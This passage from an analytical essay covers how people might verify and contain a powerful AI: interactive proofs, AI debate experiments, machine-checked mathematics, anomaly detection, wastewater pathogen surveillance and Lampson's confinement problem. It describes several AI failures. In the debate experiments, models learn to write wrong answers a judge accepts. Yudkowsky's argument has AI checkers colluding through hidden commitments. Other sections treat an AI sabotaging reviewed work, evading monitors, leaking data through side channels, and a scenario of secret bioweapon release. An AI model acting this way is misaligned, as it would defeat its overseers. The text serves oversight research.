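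Suppose a prover claims that graphs A and B are not isomorphic. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of them, shuffles its labels at random, and sends the shuffled graph to the prover, who has to say whether it came from A or B. If the graphs are not isomorphic, the shuffled graph matches only one of them, and a strong enough prover always answers correctly. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so even a prover of unlimited intelligence can only guess.

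A false claim passes one round with probability 1/2 and all 20 rounds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. The verifier never examines any of the possible relabellings. A colour-blind person can test a friend's claim that two balls have different colours in the same way, by repeatedly hiding the balls behind his back and asking the friend whether he swapped them.

If the verifier made no random choices, the conversation would add nothing to NP, because the prover could work out every question beforehand and write the whole exchange down as a certificate. The class of questions that a verifier can settle in polynomial time when it does choose at random, known as IP, equals PSPACE. Adi Shamir proved this in 1990, soon after Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan had found the main technique.

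The technique can check a prover's claim that no assignment satisfies the formula from the previous section, which has 100 variables and 400 clauses. The verifier writes 1 for true and 0 for false and turns each clause into an expression that equals 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it fails. For example, the clause (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) becomes 1 − (1 − x₁)x₂(1 − x₃). The product of all 400 expressions is a polynomial P that equals 1 at every satisfying assignment and 0 at every other assignment. Adding up P over all 2¹⁰⁰ assignments therefore counts the satisfying ones, and the prover has to show that the total is zero.

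Both sides calculate with remainders after division by a prime p larger than 2¹⁰⁰. The prover adds up P over every variable except x₁ and sends the result, a polynomial g₁ in x₁ alone. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 0, picks a random number r₁ below p, and asks the prover to justify g₁(r₁) in the same way, now with x₁ fixed at r₁ and x₂ as the free variable. After 100 rounds no variables remain, and the verifier calculates P(r₁, …, r₁₀₀) itself.

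A prover who starts from a false total has to keep sending wrong polynomials until one of them agrees with the right one at the verifier's random number. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. Here the degrees add up to at most 1,200, because each of the 400 clauses has three variables. The chance that the verifier accepts the false total is therefore at most 1,200/p, or less than one in 10²⁷.

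Shamir extended the technique to the rest of PSPACE, including long contests of attack and response. The guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but it applies only to formally stated questions. It also requires random choices that the prover can't predict. In the graph test, the coin toss has to stay private, whereas in the formula test the prover may see each random number after sending its polynomial. An AI that could predict the verifier's random numbers could cheat in both tests. The prover must also be restricted to sending messages, because if it could alter the verifier's memory, it could make the verifier accept a false claim. An honest prover must also be able to do the required computation. Summing P directly takes 2¹⁰⁰ additions, and the theorem shows that the prover needs only a polynomial amount of memory, but not that it can finish in a reasonable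 time. When the AI fails to deliver a proof, the operators can't easily tell whether it was unable or unwilling.

### Which questions would help

Bob objects that Alice's finished box is useless. She suggests asking it whether the Riemann Hypothesis has a proof in ZF, and he asks how that would save the world. She answers that the box could advance mathematics by more than people would manage in two hundred years. Bob replies that researchers at MIRI very rarely know exactly which theorem they want to prove, because most of their work is thinking of the theorems. If they had owned the box all along, he says, some branches of mathematics would be decades ahead, but their own field would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month. Letting the AI suggest theorems would give it back a rich output channel, and Bob would worry that a proposed framework for AI contained a decision-theory trick that let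 the AI take over.

The 2022 proposal lists more hopeful uses, including building software and hardware to a specification and finding security holes. Its author accepts that these would bring money and power but would not stop others from building a dangerous AI. Molecular machines might stop them, and people could perhaps specify such machines formally because chemistry follows mathematical laws. The author does not claim to know how hard that would be. Writing the specification might be most of the work.

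Item 7 of "AGI Ruin", in the version on MIRI's website, generalizes Bob's objection. Yudkowsky claims that no use of an AI is both weak enough to be safe and powerful enough to prevent others from building a dangerous one. He argues that everyone who has looked for such a use has failed, and that any act that could prevent this would take a lot of power. These are reasonable grounds for doubt, but they aren't a proof, and interactive protocols allow more possible uses than it first seems, because the AI inside the box doesn't need to be weak. The box can also be valuable to a defender with a smaller aim. For example, a proof that a particular piece of software never writes outside its own memory rules out a whole family of attacks, though it wouldn't stop others from building a dangerous AI.

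### Debate between two AIs

Most questions people would want to ask a powerful AI have no formal statement. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for such questions in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI, decides which is right. In theory, training the AIs on these verdicts would make honesty the winning strategy.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large software change. One AI writes the code, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first traces the calculation step by step. The second challenges a single step, where the code calls a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge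 then only has to look up a version number and doesn't need to read the code.

Irving and his co-authors showed that, with perfect play on both sides, a debate before a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE. The opponent takes the place of the random questions in an interactive proof. When a claim has the form "for every objection there is an answer", the opponent chooses the objection, so the judge follows only one path through the argument. This relies on Christiano's observation that a flaw is easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out, and it requires an opponent who can find the flaw.

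### When nobody can find the flaw

Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with an argument of 100 steps, each of which looks 99% likely to be true. If the steps are independent, the probability that all of them hold is only about 37%. An honest opponent can correctly say that the argument probably fails somewhere, but the rules require the opponent to identify the faulty step. If finding it would require factoring an enormous number, the opponent loses. The judge can't solve this by siding with anyone who says there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a correct argument.

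This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recount that it arose unplanned in experiments. It is worse for the defender than an ordinary hard problem because the dishonest side doesn't need to know where the flaw in its own argument is. With little effort, it can produce an argument that would take an enormous amount of work to refute. An earlier protocol avoided this by making the debater write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge. For software, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, so debate would save much less work than hoped.

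In the newer protocol, prover–estimator debate, the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim, and the process repeats until the question is simple enough for a person to judge. If Alice has built an argument whose flaw neither of them can locate, Bob can give her subclaims low probabilities, and she won't be able to show that any particular probability is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can, with not much more computation than Alice uses, produce probabilities that she can't distinguish from the truth.

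Bob can also defeat some correct arguments this way. An honest Alice is sure to win only if she can find a *stable* way of breaking up her claim, one where small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims make little difference to the conclusion. The argument of 100 steps isn't stable, since lowering each step from 99% to 98% cuts the probability of the whole from 37% to 13%. Many overlapping tests of a program would be closer to stable, because the case for the program still holds if one or two tests turn out to be weak. When no stable version exists, the protocol rejects the argument, so instability makes the protocol less useful but no less safe.

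The theorem also assumes that both true and false answers have proofs that a verifier could check with the help of human judgement, and that this judgement is correct on the simplest questions. Its guarantee is an average over many questions, which is enough for training, where an occasional mistake does little harm, but not for a defender who is about to act on a single answer. An earlier preprint of the theorem defined stability wrongly, in terms of conditional probabilities, and three of the authors later found and corrected the error.

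A debate also releases far more than one bit of information. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters who are honest and stick to their task can still disclose unwanted information through the transcript.

### Experiments with weaker judges

Researchers have tested debate by pairing strong models with weaker judges on questions whose answers the researchers already knew. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a contest between players with Elo ratings, the scores used in chess. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger chess player would expect to score about ten points out of eleven, the weaker side's oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden roles), 10.0% in finding backdoors in code and 9.4% in a wargame. These rates fell when the overseen system was stronger.

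Whether the judge benefits depends on how it treats the critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems and grid puzzles whose answers a computer can score. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model gave the verdict. In one pair, the strong model could solve 62.5% of the puzzles on its own and the judge could solve 12.5%. They compared this setup with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

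Debate raised the judges' score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. The gain came mostly from rejecting wrong answers. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and after the critique the judge checked much less and took the critic's objection as evidence in itself. A single critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

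An AI that trains against a judge can learn the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied this at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems. A fixed, weaker model judged a stronger model's answers, and its judgments determined the stronger model's rewards. When the stronger model trained alone, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

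The improvement of two points is modest. Kenton and colleagues give more weight to the fact that accuracy didn't collapse afterwards, since on real tasks nobody would have the true answers needed to know when to stop. In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, right or wrong, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also stopped the critic from explaining itself fully. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained by debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers limit them.

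With human judges, the results of debate are positive but small. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 decisions by people on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters. By design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a consultancy with one AI adviser changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. But each question had only two possible answers, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3%.

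Debate did not consistently help weaker AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be chance. Human judges can also be open to persuasion in ways that such a test doesn't reveal. For very weak AI judges, having the models cooperate may work better than having them debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, from July 2026, two models worked through their disagreement together. This beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but did 2.8% to 3.7% worse for stronger ones.

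None of these judges is nearly as reliable as the graph test, where 20 more rounds cut the risk by another factor of a million. Repeating an interactive proof helps because each round uses a fresh coin toss, but a judge with a fixed bias may reach the same wrong answer every time a debate is repeated.

### Checkers that fail together

The same difficulty arises when the critics are AIs. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, both debaters were copies of one model, and Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to play both sides. When one model plays both sides and has a blind spot, the critic may miss the same errors that the proposer makes. A defender who treats two such checks as independent will overestimate how many attacks they catch together. If each check misses 10% of attacks, both will miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks.

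Item 35 of "AGI Ruin" adds that AIs set to check each other might deliberately cooperate. Yudkowsky imagines one AI that designs a molecular machine and wants to fill the universe with staples, and another that checks the design and wants paperclips instead. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets the design through. This works if the checker can verify the commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, which Yudkowsky says human-level minds can't do. In a simpler version, the designer hides code in the machine for a new superintelligence, and a superhuman checker can see that this superintelligence would divide the universe between the two AIs.

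This is an argument about future systems, and the experiments above neither confirm nor refute it. Such a deal is possible even when one debater's gain is the other's loss, because an AI may care about something outside the game. A weaker checker makes the deal harder to strike but also misses more attacks. A program that checks formal proofs avoids this trade-off, because it has no goals that anyone could bargain with and doesn't need to be as clever as the prover to be reliable.

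### Machine-checked mathematics in 2026

Such programs had a large practical test in 2026. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, had already shown why mathematicians need them. Referees spent years on its hundreds of pages and extensive computer calculations but could not certify the whole proof, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it, according to *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* in The Indian Express. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013, is a programming language for this purpose. A user writes definitions, a statement and a proof in Lean, and the computer checks that each step follows.

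In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) still described its model's research-level proofs as hard to verify without expert review. By August, the company was publishing ten new results with Lean proofs. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, staff say they helped formalize the proofs and take responsibility for their correctness, although an AI generated the arguments. The computing for the solutions cost roughly $2,000 at OpenAI's public prices, according to a company estimate quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

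In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, according to the company, it took about 88 hours to find the proof and 17 to formalize and verify it. Mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but could learn very little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). This is good evidence for one part of the reply, that people can have strong grounds for accepting a result even if they could not have invented the argument and do not currently understand it.

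On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. The unnamed model behind them had received roughly 4,000 problems, and the company published what it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had been formally verified in Lean.

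Overall, about 42% of the main results had Lean verification, according to the repository figures in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expected errors, some perhaps serious, among the proofs without Lean verification. Readers must check those proofs themselves. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, about one of the high-profile results. The model's reply described the result as a serious hallucination. The weaker model may have been right, or it may have been unable to follow the argument, and we can't tell which from its reply alone.

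Lean can correctly check a proof of a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they intended. Small conventions can change what it means. In Lean, 1 divided by 0 is 0, and so is 3 minus 5 when both are natural numbers, so a formula that looks familiar may have an unexpected meaning in such cases. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from them. If the AI also translates the question into Lean, it is in effect choosing what it has to prove.

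The Navier–Stokes result is a mild example of this gap. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI suggested that its models may have found two different proofs. Even so, Lean's check of the code did not verify the argument in the paper.

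On a public leaderboard for proofs in Lean, people carefully review each new problem before it joins the collection, and a program checks the submitted solutions. Human review is feasible because a statement is usually much shorter than its proof, but it still takes expertise, and experts sometimes miss what a statement implies. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* reports that independent researchers found that one of OpenAI's proofs, on the difficulty of computing with logical circuits, also settled a harder problem than the one the company had posed. That surprise was welcome, but when a defender publishes a verified object, the verification covers only the property he asked about, and the object may be useful for something else.

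Mathematics also suits such checks because its definitions can include everything that matters about its objects, while a description of a real computer or laboratory may leave something out.

### Refusing an answer

Mathematicians could tolerate these uncertainties because an unread proof has no effect. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October manuscripts AI junk and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Deleting a correct proof would have cost mathematics some time. OpenAI has also withheld a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, according to Hindustan Times, and the physicists can take as long as they like to decide.

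A laboratory with an AI in a box has the same advantage, as long as the AI can't get out. Refusing may put the laboratory behind its competitors, but it still makes the decision.

An AI that is already acting in the world doesn't have to submit anything. An interactive proof needs a prover that tries to convince the verifier, and a debate needs two sides that accept the judge's authority. A hospital can refuse to install a program that arrives without a proof, but if an intruder is changing patient records with a stolen password, the hospital can respond only after somebody notices that the records are wrong.

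## Checking effects when the attack is unknown

A hospital can discover that somebody is changing its patient records without knowing how the intruder got in. Suppose it keeps a second copy of every patient's blood group on a machine with no network connection. Blood groups almost never change, except after some bone marrow transplants, so when the copies differ, a member of staff has usually corrected a mistake and signed for it. Staff compare the copies every night and typically find two or three differences. One night they find forty, and nobody has signed for any. The intruder may have stolen a password, bribed a clerk or used a flaw that no one has heard of. Whichever it was, the staff can stop relying on the records, test the patients' blood again and restore the old copy.

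### From a measurement to an alarm

Setting up an effect check like this one takes four steps:

1. Choose a quantity, Q, that the harm must change. The hospital uses the number of unexplained differences between the copies.
2. Establish a baseline, b, which is the value of Q when nothing is wrong.
3. Set a threshold, t, so that an alarm sounds when Q exceeds b by more than t.
4. Decide in advance what to do when the alarm sounds.

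The check catches an attack a on the system S if Harm(S, a) implies Q − b > t. For the check to catch every attack, this must hold for every a, including attacks nobody has imagined. The defender doesn't have to list them, but he needs a reason to believe that none can do the harm while leaving Q near its baseline. Sometimes this is true almost by definition. A wrong blood group in the records differs from the right one, however it got there. In other cases Q is only a symptom that usually accompanies the harm, such as unusual traffic on a network, and an attacker may find a way to do the harm without the symptom.

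Most of the work comes before any attack. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay about which tasks AI learns easily, observes that people can make checking easier by preparing for it, as an examiner does by writing an answer key. The hospital's clean copy serves the same purpose.

### Looking for a virus nobody has described

Most laboratory tests for viruses look for a particular virus. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a genetic sequence that the laboratory chose in advance until there is enough to measure, so it misses a virus that lacks that sequence. Metagenomic sequencing reads whatever genetic material is in a sample, in short fragments, and a computer then works out what they came from. A laboratory that sequences sewage this way can detect a virus that no one has described, even if the people infected with it haven't seen a doctor.

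CASPER, an American network of laboratories, does this on a large scale. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples from 27 sites, which cover 13 million people in nine states. The network produced 1.2 trillion read pairs (a read pair is two readings from one fragment), and its data followed the trends in PCR and clinical tests for Covid-19, influenza A and RSV, another common respiratory virus.

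Testing for everything at once makes any one thing harder to detect. *Sequencing the wastewater virome*, a review, cites a study that could assign fewer than 0.6% of its readings to viruses, even after concentrating the viruses. In *Evaluating metagenomics and targeted approaches for diagnosis and surveillance of viruses*, a method that first captures material from 3,153 known viruses was at least 10 to 100 times more sensitive than untargeted sequencing.

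A virus that is going to infect most of a city has to become more common there. If infected people shed it into the sewers, its share of the sewage should grow, whatever it does to the body. This makes growth an attractive choice for Q. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, an early-warning project now called SecureBio Detection, looked for growth in 84 billion read pairs from one city. Its *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025) reports that so many short sequences were growing exponentially that the team could not process them all, and it turned to methods that it could finish sooner.

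The method it already uses is narrower. It looks for a reading that only partly matches a known virus, which may mean that somebody has altered the virus. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Detecting genetically engineered viruses* shows how much the number of flags depends on the threshold. In 35 billion read pairs, flagging every suspicious join on its first appearance gave about 12,000 flags. Requiring two sightings of the same join reduced this to 14, and requiring three reduced it to 4. Of the 14, eight were accidents of the sequencing process, five came from gaps in the reference databases, and one was a real engineered sequence, a harmless laboratory tool derived from HIV. A stricter threshold takes more money or time because each additional sighting requires more sequencing.

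The baseline also has to be local. The program raised 64 flags in only 25 billion read pairs from a different laboratory, in California. Many of the flags came from one kind of error that the program did not yet exclude.

To estimate how early such a system could raise the alarm, researchers usually start with the fraction of readings that comes from a virus when 1% of people have it, as SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* explains. For the Covid-19 virus, the Observatory estimated one reading in 7.7 million for a week when 1% of people caught it. Only about 1.2% of the readings from an altered virus would show the join, or one in 640 million readings overall. A weekly run of 25 billion readings would therefore contain about 39 useful ones at that level of infection, and about 4 if only 0.1% of people caught the virus that week.

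The Observatory simulated an alarm that sounded only after the join had appeared in two samples. In the median run, 0.2% of the population had been infected by then, or 2,000 people in a city of a million. In the worst tenth of runs, it was at least 0.5%, or 5,000 people. The system would cost about $1.5 million a year. These figures are for a virus that people shed as they shed the Covid-19 virus, and the Observatory later found that common cold viruses are harder to detect in sewage.

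The Observatory also kept the program's code private, because the details could help somebody design a virus that the program would miss. Secrecy is weak protection against an opponent who may work out the details independently. A check on growth would be harder to evade, since an attacker who wants an epidemic needs growth, but that check produced too many signals to use.

After an alarm, *High-throughput sequencing reveals the virome characteristics of wastewater in Gansu Province, China* recommends taking another sample and confirming the signal by a different method, such as PCR. A targeted test like PCR is more sensitive, and it becomes useful once sequencing has shown what to look for. Some unexpected findings turn out to be harmless. An unfamiliar strain of mumps found in sewage near an international airport matched a vaccine used outside the United States, and SecureBio (2026) concluded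 that it probably came from someone vaccinated shortly before flying in.

### Intruders on a network

Computer security has a similar pair of methods. Signature matching compares files and network traffic with a catalogue of known attacks. It raises few false alarms and usually identifies the attack, but the catalogue doesn't contain newly invented attacks. Anomaly detection compares activity with a model of what is normal for that user or machine. Dorothy Denning, an American computer scientist, argued in 1987 that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using the system abnormally, so records of its use should reveal the intrusion.

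Suppose a hospital server sends an average of 2 gigabytes to outside addresses each night, and the amount varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 gigabytes. The hospital sets an alarm to go off at three standard deviations above the average, or 2.9 gigabytes. If the nightly amounts follow a bell curve, harmless variation will set it off about once in 740 nights. An intruder who copies 40 gigabytes of records to an outside address in one night will set it off, whatever program he uses.

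A patient intruder could take 0.1 gigabytes a night instead. He would need 400 nights and would set off only one or two alarms, which the hospital might dismiss as chance. Checking the total for the last 100 nights would work better. After 100 nights he has added 10 gigabytes, while the ordinary variation in a 100-night total is only about 3, so the hospital would probably notice with three quarters of the records still safe. But if the software keeps recalculating its baseline from recent nights, his theft gradually becomes part of that baseline.

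Real traffic also spikes more often than a bell curve predicts. A new scanner or a delayed backup can send far more data than usual without any attack. Defenders can avoid some false alarms by monitoring something that normal work shouldn't affect. For example, the hospital might add a record for a patient who doesn't exist. Staff have no reason to open it, so the expected number of accesses is zero and a single one justifies an investigation. But an intruder who recognises the decoy will leave it alone.

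### Ten attacks in a million events

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. A detector might examine a million events a day, 10 of which are attacks, and detect 99% of the attacks while raising a false alarm for 0.1% of the harmless events. On an average day it would flag 9.9 attacks and about 1,000 harmless events, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. At five minutes per alarm, investigating them all would take 84 hours a day, or the work of ten or eleven full-time analysts.

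Detecting the last 1% of attacks would hardly change these figures. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000. Stefan Axelsson, a Swedish computer scientist, argued in 1999 that this makes the ability to suppress false alarms, rather than to recognise attacks, the main limit on intrusion detection.

A second check on the flagged events helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, it leaves about 1 false alarm and 9.8 real attacks a day. It also doubles the missed attacks, from about 36 a year to 73. The Observatory's rule about repeated sightings works the same way, because an accidental join rarely occurs twice in the same place.

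In practice, most of the work is still dealing with false alarms. By July 2025 the Observatory had processed 892 billion read pairs and flagged 413 groups of readings for people to review. Most were false positives. Another 43 came from genomes that the program was right to flag but that posed no danger, mostly contamination from other work in the same laboratory. As the data grew, there were almost too many flags for people to review, so SecureBio gave the flagged readings to AI models along with a search tool and written criteria. This cut the human workload by about 80%. The same cut in the example would still leave about 200 alarms a day, and it only helps if the models rarely dismiss a real signal. SecureBio gives no figure for how often they do.

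Misses are harder to count than false alarms because there is no alert to prompt an investigation. CASPER has detected measles in sewage 21 times, once when there was a single case among more than a million people. But SecureBio points out that to know the system's sensitivity, it would also have to find out how many monitored areas had measles that the system missed. Doctors' records could supply much of that information for measles, but no such records exist for an attack that nobody has imagined.

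### Barriers that need no alarm

A barrier avoids the problem of alarms because it works all the time. An air filter removes particles from a room whatever virus they carry, and nobody has to know the virus is there. Ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet (UVC) lamps work in much the same way. In computing, a data diode is a link whose hardware carries signals in only one direction, so an intruder can't send stolen files back through it, whatever software he writes. A bank can limit what an account pays out in a day. A defender can build a barrier without knowing what the attack will be, but has to know which route it must take.

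In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, proposed a wider programme built around such defences. He called it "d/acc", short for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential acceleration. He wanted people to speed up technologies that favour defence, without giving central authorities more power. For airborne disease he imagined much cleaner indoor air, automatic detection of outbreaks, and locally made vaccines within a month of a pandemic's start. He cited cryptocurrency as evidence that computer defences can hold, because anyone who broke into users' wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars. Thieves have taken a good deal of it, but most has not been stolen in over a decade.

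In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin describes an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Most people do nothing at first and rely on the filters and ventilation around them. Later, 60% of people wear a mask when a pocket air tester detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive. Because the air is already so clean, this ends the outbreak within two months. The criticism he found most compelling was that powerful AI might arrive in a few years, before anyone has built these defences. If liability laws proved too weak, he would favour a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two to allow more time to prepare.

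Buterin quantifies the biological argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superintelligent AI secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen engineered biological agents, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin guesses that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, telling people immediately that they are infected by a factor of 3, and a mild strengthening of the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, within his overall range of 10 to 20. He thinks this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

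These are rough guesses, and the claim about measles holds only at the upper end of the range. One person with measles is usually estimated to infect 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, and an outbreak dies out only if that number falls below 1. Dividing it by 18 gives 0.7 to 1, but dividing it by 10 gives 1.2 to 1.8. The factor of 3 also depends on a test that detects the infection and on people who then stay at home. Without that factor the reduction is only sixfold, which would stop a virus that each infected person passes to three others, but not one as contagious as measles.

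Buterin also expects widespread sequencing to expose the secret phase of such an attack, even if the AI releases several biological agents that are dangerous only in combination. Sequencing might well reveal them, but someone would then have to treat an apparently harmless virus as an emergency, when reviewers have so far been right to treat harmless engineered sequences as no threat.

He says his defences work only if the AI doesn't control all the local bodies responsible for physical security, can't hack everyone's defences at once, and hasn't persuaded people that they needn't defend themselves. He also assumes that other AIs are not far behind the strongest. If the strongest can cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can fit buildings with lamps and filters. He accepts that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. Strong uncontainability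 is most worrying in that situation. He calls his arguments speculative, and the biological ones leave out mosquito-sized drones and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules).

### How many misses a defender can afford

If a defender faces 100 independent attacks and has a 99% chance of catching each one, his chance of catching them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that to 99%, he would need about a 99.99% chance of catching each one.

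Wentworth and Christiano disagreed about how much this matters. Wentworth argued that catching fraud is easier than committing it only if investigators aren't expected to catch all or even most of it. He made the same point about reviewers who face a death sentence for missing a flaw. Christiano granted that the chance of catching a given fraud may not be very high, but replied that a meaningful chance is exactly what people need to delegate work to AI.

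Christiano's standard is convincing when an AI does many tasks and people can withdraw it after catching it once. Suppose it sabotages 100 pieces of work and reviewers have a 5% chance of catching each one. They will catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. On average they will accept 19 sabotaged pieces before they catch one, so they must be able to repair the damage afterward.

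When one miss is decisive, the defender gets no such benefit from repetition. An AI that can win with a single attack has no reason to risk exposure by trying smaller ones first. Shutting it down after the first attack he catches would prevent the other 99, but it doesn't lower the chance that he misses the first. With a 99% detector, he still loses 1% of the time. If the 100 attacks come from separate attackers, or from one he can't shut down, his chance of catching them all is again 37%.

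Even the 1% is probably too optimistic. A detection rate is an average over the attacks used to test the detector, and an intelligent attacker doesn't choose among them at random. If a detector always catches 99 kinds of attack out of 100 and never catches the other, its average is 99%, but it catches nothing from an attacker who has found the other kind and uses it. To be 95% confident of a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, testers would need to see the detector catch about 30,000 independent attacks in a row, and those would probably not include the attacks of an agent that knows things the testers don't.

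Imperfect defences might still deter an attack. Buterin argues that an AI already in a powerful position would hesitate if it had a high chance of even partial failure. Let c be the chance that the attack fails, G what the AI gains if it succeeds, and L what it loses if it fails. Attacking is worthwhile only if (1 − c)G > cL. If c is 20%, the AI is better off holding back when L is more than four times G. But an AI that expects its developers to replace it next week may have little to lose, and a strongly uncontainable one may know that c is much lower than the defenders believe.

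Christiano's standard therefore suits research and other work whose errors people can find and fix later. Wentworth's standard is the right one when the first missed error can't be undone.

### When an effect check protects

For an effect check, premises 2 to 5 of the reply amount to four conditions. Every route to the harm must cross a boundary that the defenders measure, the quantity they measure must track the harm, the signal must come before the damage is irreversible, and the signal must be judged soundly.

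Sewage monitoring meets the first condition only for infections that people shed into a monitored sewer. Households with septic tanks are outside the boundary, just as side channels are outside a computer's monitored routes. The second condition requires that the amount of genetic material rise with the number of infections and that the laboratory's instruments measure it correctly. An attacker who understood a physical regularity that the instruments' designers did not might stop the measurements from tracking infections.

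A check can detect an attack and still fail to prevent harm, because the result arrives too late or staff dismiss it. CASPER's fastest result so far took seven days from collecting a sample to telling a local health partner, and SecureBio hopes to reach five days and eventually three. The hospital compares its records every night, so a patient could receive the wrong blood in the afternoon, before the comparison runs. And if a caller convinces the night staff that the forty differences come from a software update, the wrong blood groups will stay in the records even though the comparison found them.

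Once installed, a barrier such as an air filter works without anyone having to read a signal or respond in time. But an air filter doesn't protect against poison in the water supply.

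## Side channels: effects that pass outside the monitored routes

For more than fifty years, computer scientists have studied routes that bypass every measured boundary, mostly in cases where an untrusted program handles a secret. The secret gets out even though every monitor works as intended, because it leaves by a route the designers hadn't thought of as one.

### Lampson's confined program

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. If the program does its job badly, the customer has the wrong outputs as evidence, but he will generally see no sign that it has passed his data to its owner. Lampson calls the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

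Suppose a hospital runs an outside firm's program on its patient records. The hospital can stop the program from sending messages or writing files that the firm can read, but the firm still has to receive a bill. If the program can set any amount up to 999.99, the bill has 100,000 possible values and can carry about 16 bits, enough to pick out one patient among 65,000. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three classes:

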